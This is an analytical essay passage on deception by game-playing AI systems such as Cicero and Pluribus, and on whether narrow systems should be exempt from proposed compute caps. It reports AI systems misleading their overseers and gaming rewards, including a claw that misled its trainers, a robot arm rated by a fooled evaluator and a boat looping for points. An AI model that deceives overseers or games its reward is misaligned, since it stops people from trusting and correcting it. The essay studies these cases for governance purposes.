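"AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions" argues that the research behind AlphaStar and Cicero can contribute to later deceptive products and openly released models, even if each program can only play its own game. The danger is that people will reuse the methods, not that AlphaStar's network will deceive anyone outside StarCraft II.

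The history of these programs supports part of that argument. SearchBot applied the poker programs' methods to Diplomacy, and Cicero later combined strategic planning with a model that could negotiate in English. Within a few years, poker research had contributed to work on a system that made false promises to people. But the shared methods were general ones for search and learning, which researchers also use in chess and Go, where both players see the whole board. A rule triggered by bluffing would therefore cover a poker program but not a chess program built with much the same techniques.

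Starace and colleagues also argue that techniques from games transfer directly to more dangerous settings, but their examples are mostly systems that talk or build trust. A chatbot that befriends players to influence their decisions resembles one that befriends people to steal their identities, whereas a program that overbets with weak hands has no obvious criminal counterpart. They propose four levels of safeguards for deception research, based on what a mechanism could enable rather than what its creators intend. The worst score on any of five measures determines the level. Their case studies at the lowest level include Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker. That placement seems more sensible than grouping it with systems that governments ban.

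Park and colleagues also suggest, more defensibly, that an ethics board might have asked Meta whether Diplomacy was the right game for studying cooperation between people and AI, since its players compete for world domination. A purely collaborative game would give a system less to gain from misleading its partners. But it would also leave out a problem common to many real agreements, how to cooperate with someone whose interests partly conflict with yours.

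### What proposed limits on AI training exempt

Anyone proposing to halt or cap the training of advanced AI has to decide what to do with narrow systems. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a moratorium on dangerous AI development that was meant to preserve the benefits of safe systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team give much more exact terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

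Their draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform:

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, and approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

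These limits apply whether or not a system uses language, and the draft's definition of a training run explicitly includes self-play. A technical body may make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. The United States and China could each veto these exceptions. Game programs are not on the list, though the director could presumably add them.

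Most of the poker programs would not need an exception. Pluribus computed its blueprint in 12,400 core hours. Even at a generous 100 billion operations per second per core, that is about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than 1/2,000 of the level at which monitoring begins. The draft also defines training as adjusting the parameters of a neural network, so computing a blueprint stored as tables might not count as training.

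DeepNash's case is less clear. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, that week would cost about $8,000, so DeepNash's estimated training cost of $3 million to $4.5 million would buy roughly 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepNash probably used much less, because self-play rarely keeps chips fully busy. Still, a program that only plays Stratego could plausibly need the approval of two governments, and a larger one could be illegal without an exception.

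Scher and colleagues would prefer to base limits on what a system can do, but point out that nobody can confidently predict this before training. In their rules on research, they do take purpose into account. They permit and encourage work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for particular tasks, if it does not advance general cognitive abilities. They restrict better methods for training general-purpose systems if those methods would bring superintelligence much closer or make it much cheaper to build. A better poker program would seem to be allowed. A successor to Student of Games might not be, since its purpose would be to provide a method that works across many games.

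The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models fall under the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI, but are not legally binding. A model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission focuses on language because, in its view, models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other type of output gives them such a wide range of abilities.

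One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to play chess or video games. The model falls outside the rules because it generates none of the listed outputs, and its narrow range of tasks supports the same conclusion. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions, so a model without language could still be covered if it competently performed a wide range of tasks.

### Three possible tests for an exemption

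Language and narrowness are natural tests for exempting a system from a halt on frontier training. The cases in which systems misled their overseers suggest another test, which is whether human judgement contributes to the reward. Three systems give different results:

| Test | Pluribus | Diplodocus | The claw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses no language | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Works in only one domain | Passes | Passes | Passes |
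| Has no human judgement in its reward | Passes | Passes if only people's scores count | Fails |

The absence of language is the easiest of these criteria to check, because inspectors can look at a system's inputs and outputs. It also excludes the systems most likely to know something about their overseers. But the claw meets this criterion, and it is the only one of the three systems reported to have misled the people training it. A system can therefore deceive an overseer without language, although language makes it easier.

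A test based on confinement to one domain would also miss the claw, which learned a single simulated task. Narrow systems can also be high-stakes. Dharna and colleagues note that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many of these game programs, has also controlled plasma in fusion reactors and helped to design computer chips. A system that planned real troop movements would work in one domain, and a misleading report from it could get people killed. Regulators would also have to decide how wide a domain can be. Diplomacy is one game, but "negotiation" might cover much of business and politics.

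A test based on human judgement does identify the claw, but its wording matters for Diplodocus. Diplodocus learned from game scores and a penalty for departing from the way people play, and nobody rated it during training. It would fail a test that excluded any use of human behaviour in the reward, even though the penalty gave it no incentive to impress or mislead a rater.

The same test would miss other systems that misled their overseers. An automatic measurement selected Ofria's organisms, and a neural network scored the robot arm that opened the wrong drawer. Like the claw, both had an evaluator that could rate a bad result as a good one. A better test would therefore be whether the system can raise its reward by changing how its performance looks without improving the performance itself. Pluribus cannot, because it is credited with more chips only when it wins them. The poker program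 in the example with the raters can, even though its inputs and moves are the same as before.

This test also has drawbacks. Developers often use human judgement because they can't write down what they want, and a rule against using it could push them towards cruder rewards. The boat that circled a lagoon for points did the wrong thing even though its score was accurate. The test covers only deception, whereas a halt meant to prevent superintelligence would need to limit a sufficiently capable system even if its reward were impossible to fake.

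An exemption would also have to lapse when a system changes. Developers could train an exempt poker program further on people's ratings, or add a language model to a Diplomacy planner so it can negotiate. Inspectors who had approved only the planner would then have to examine the combined system.
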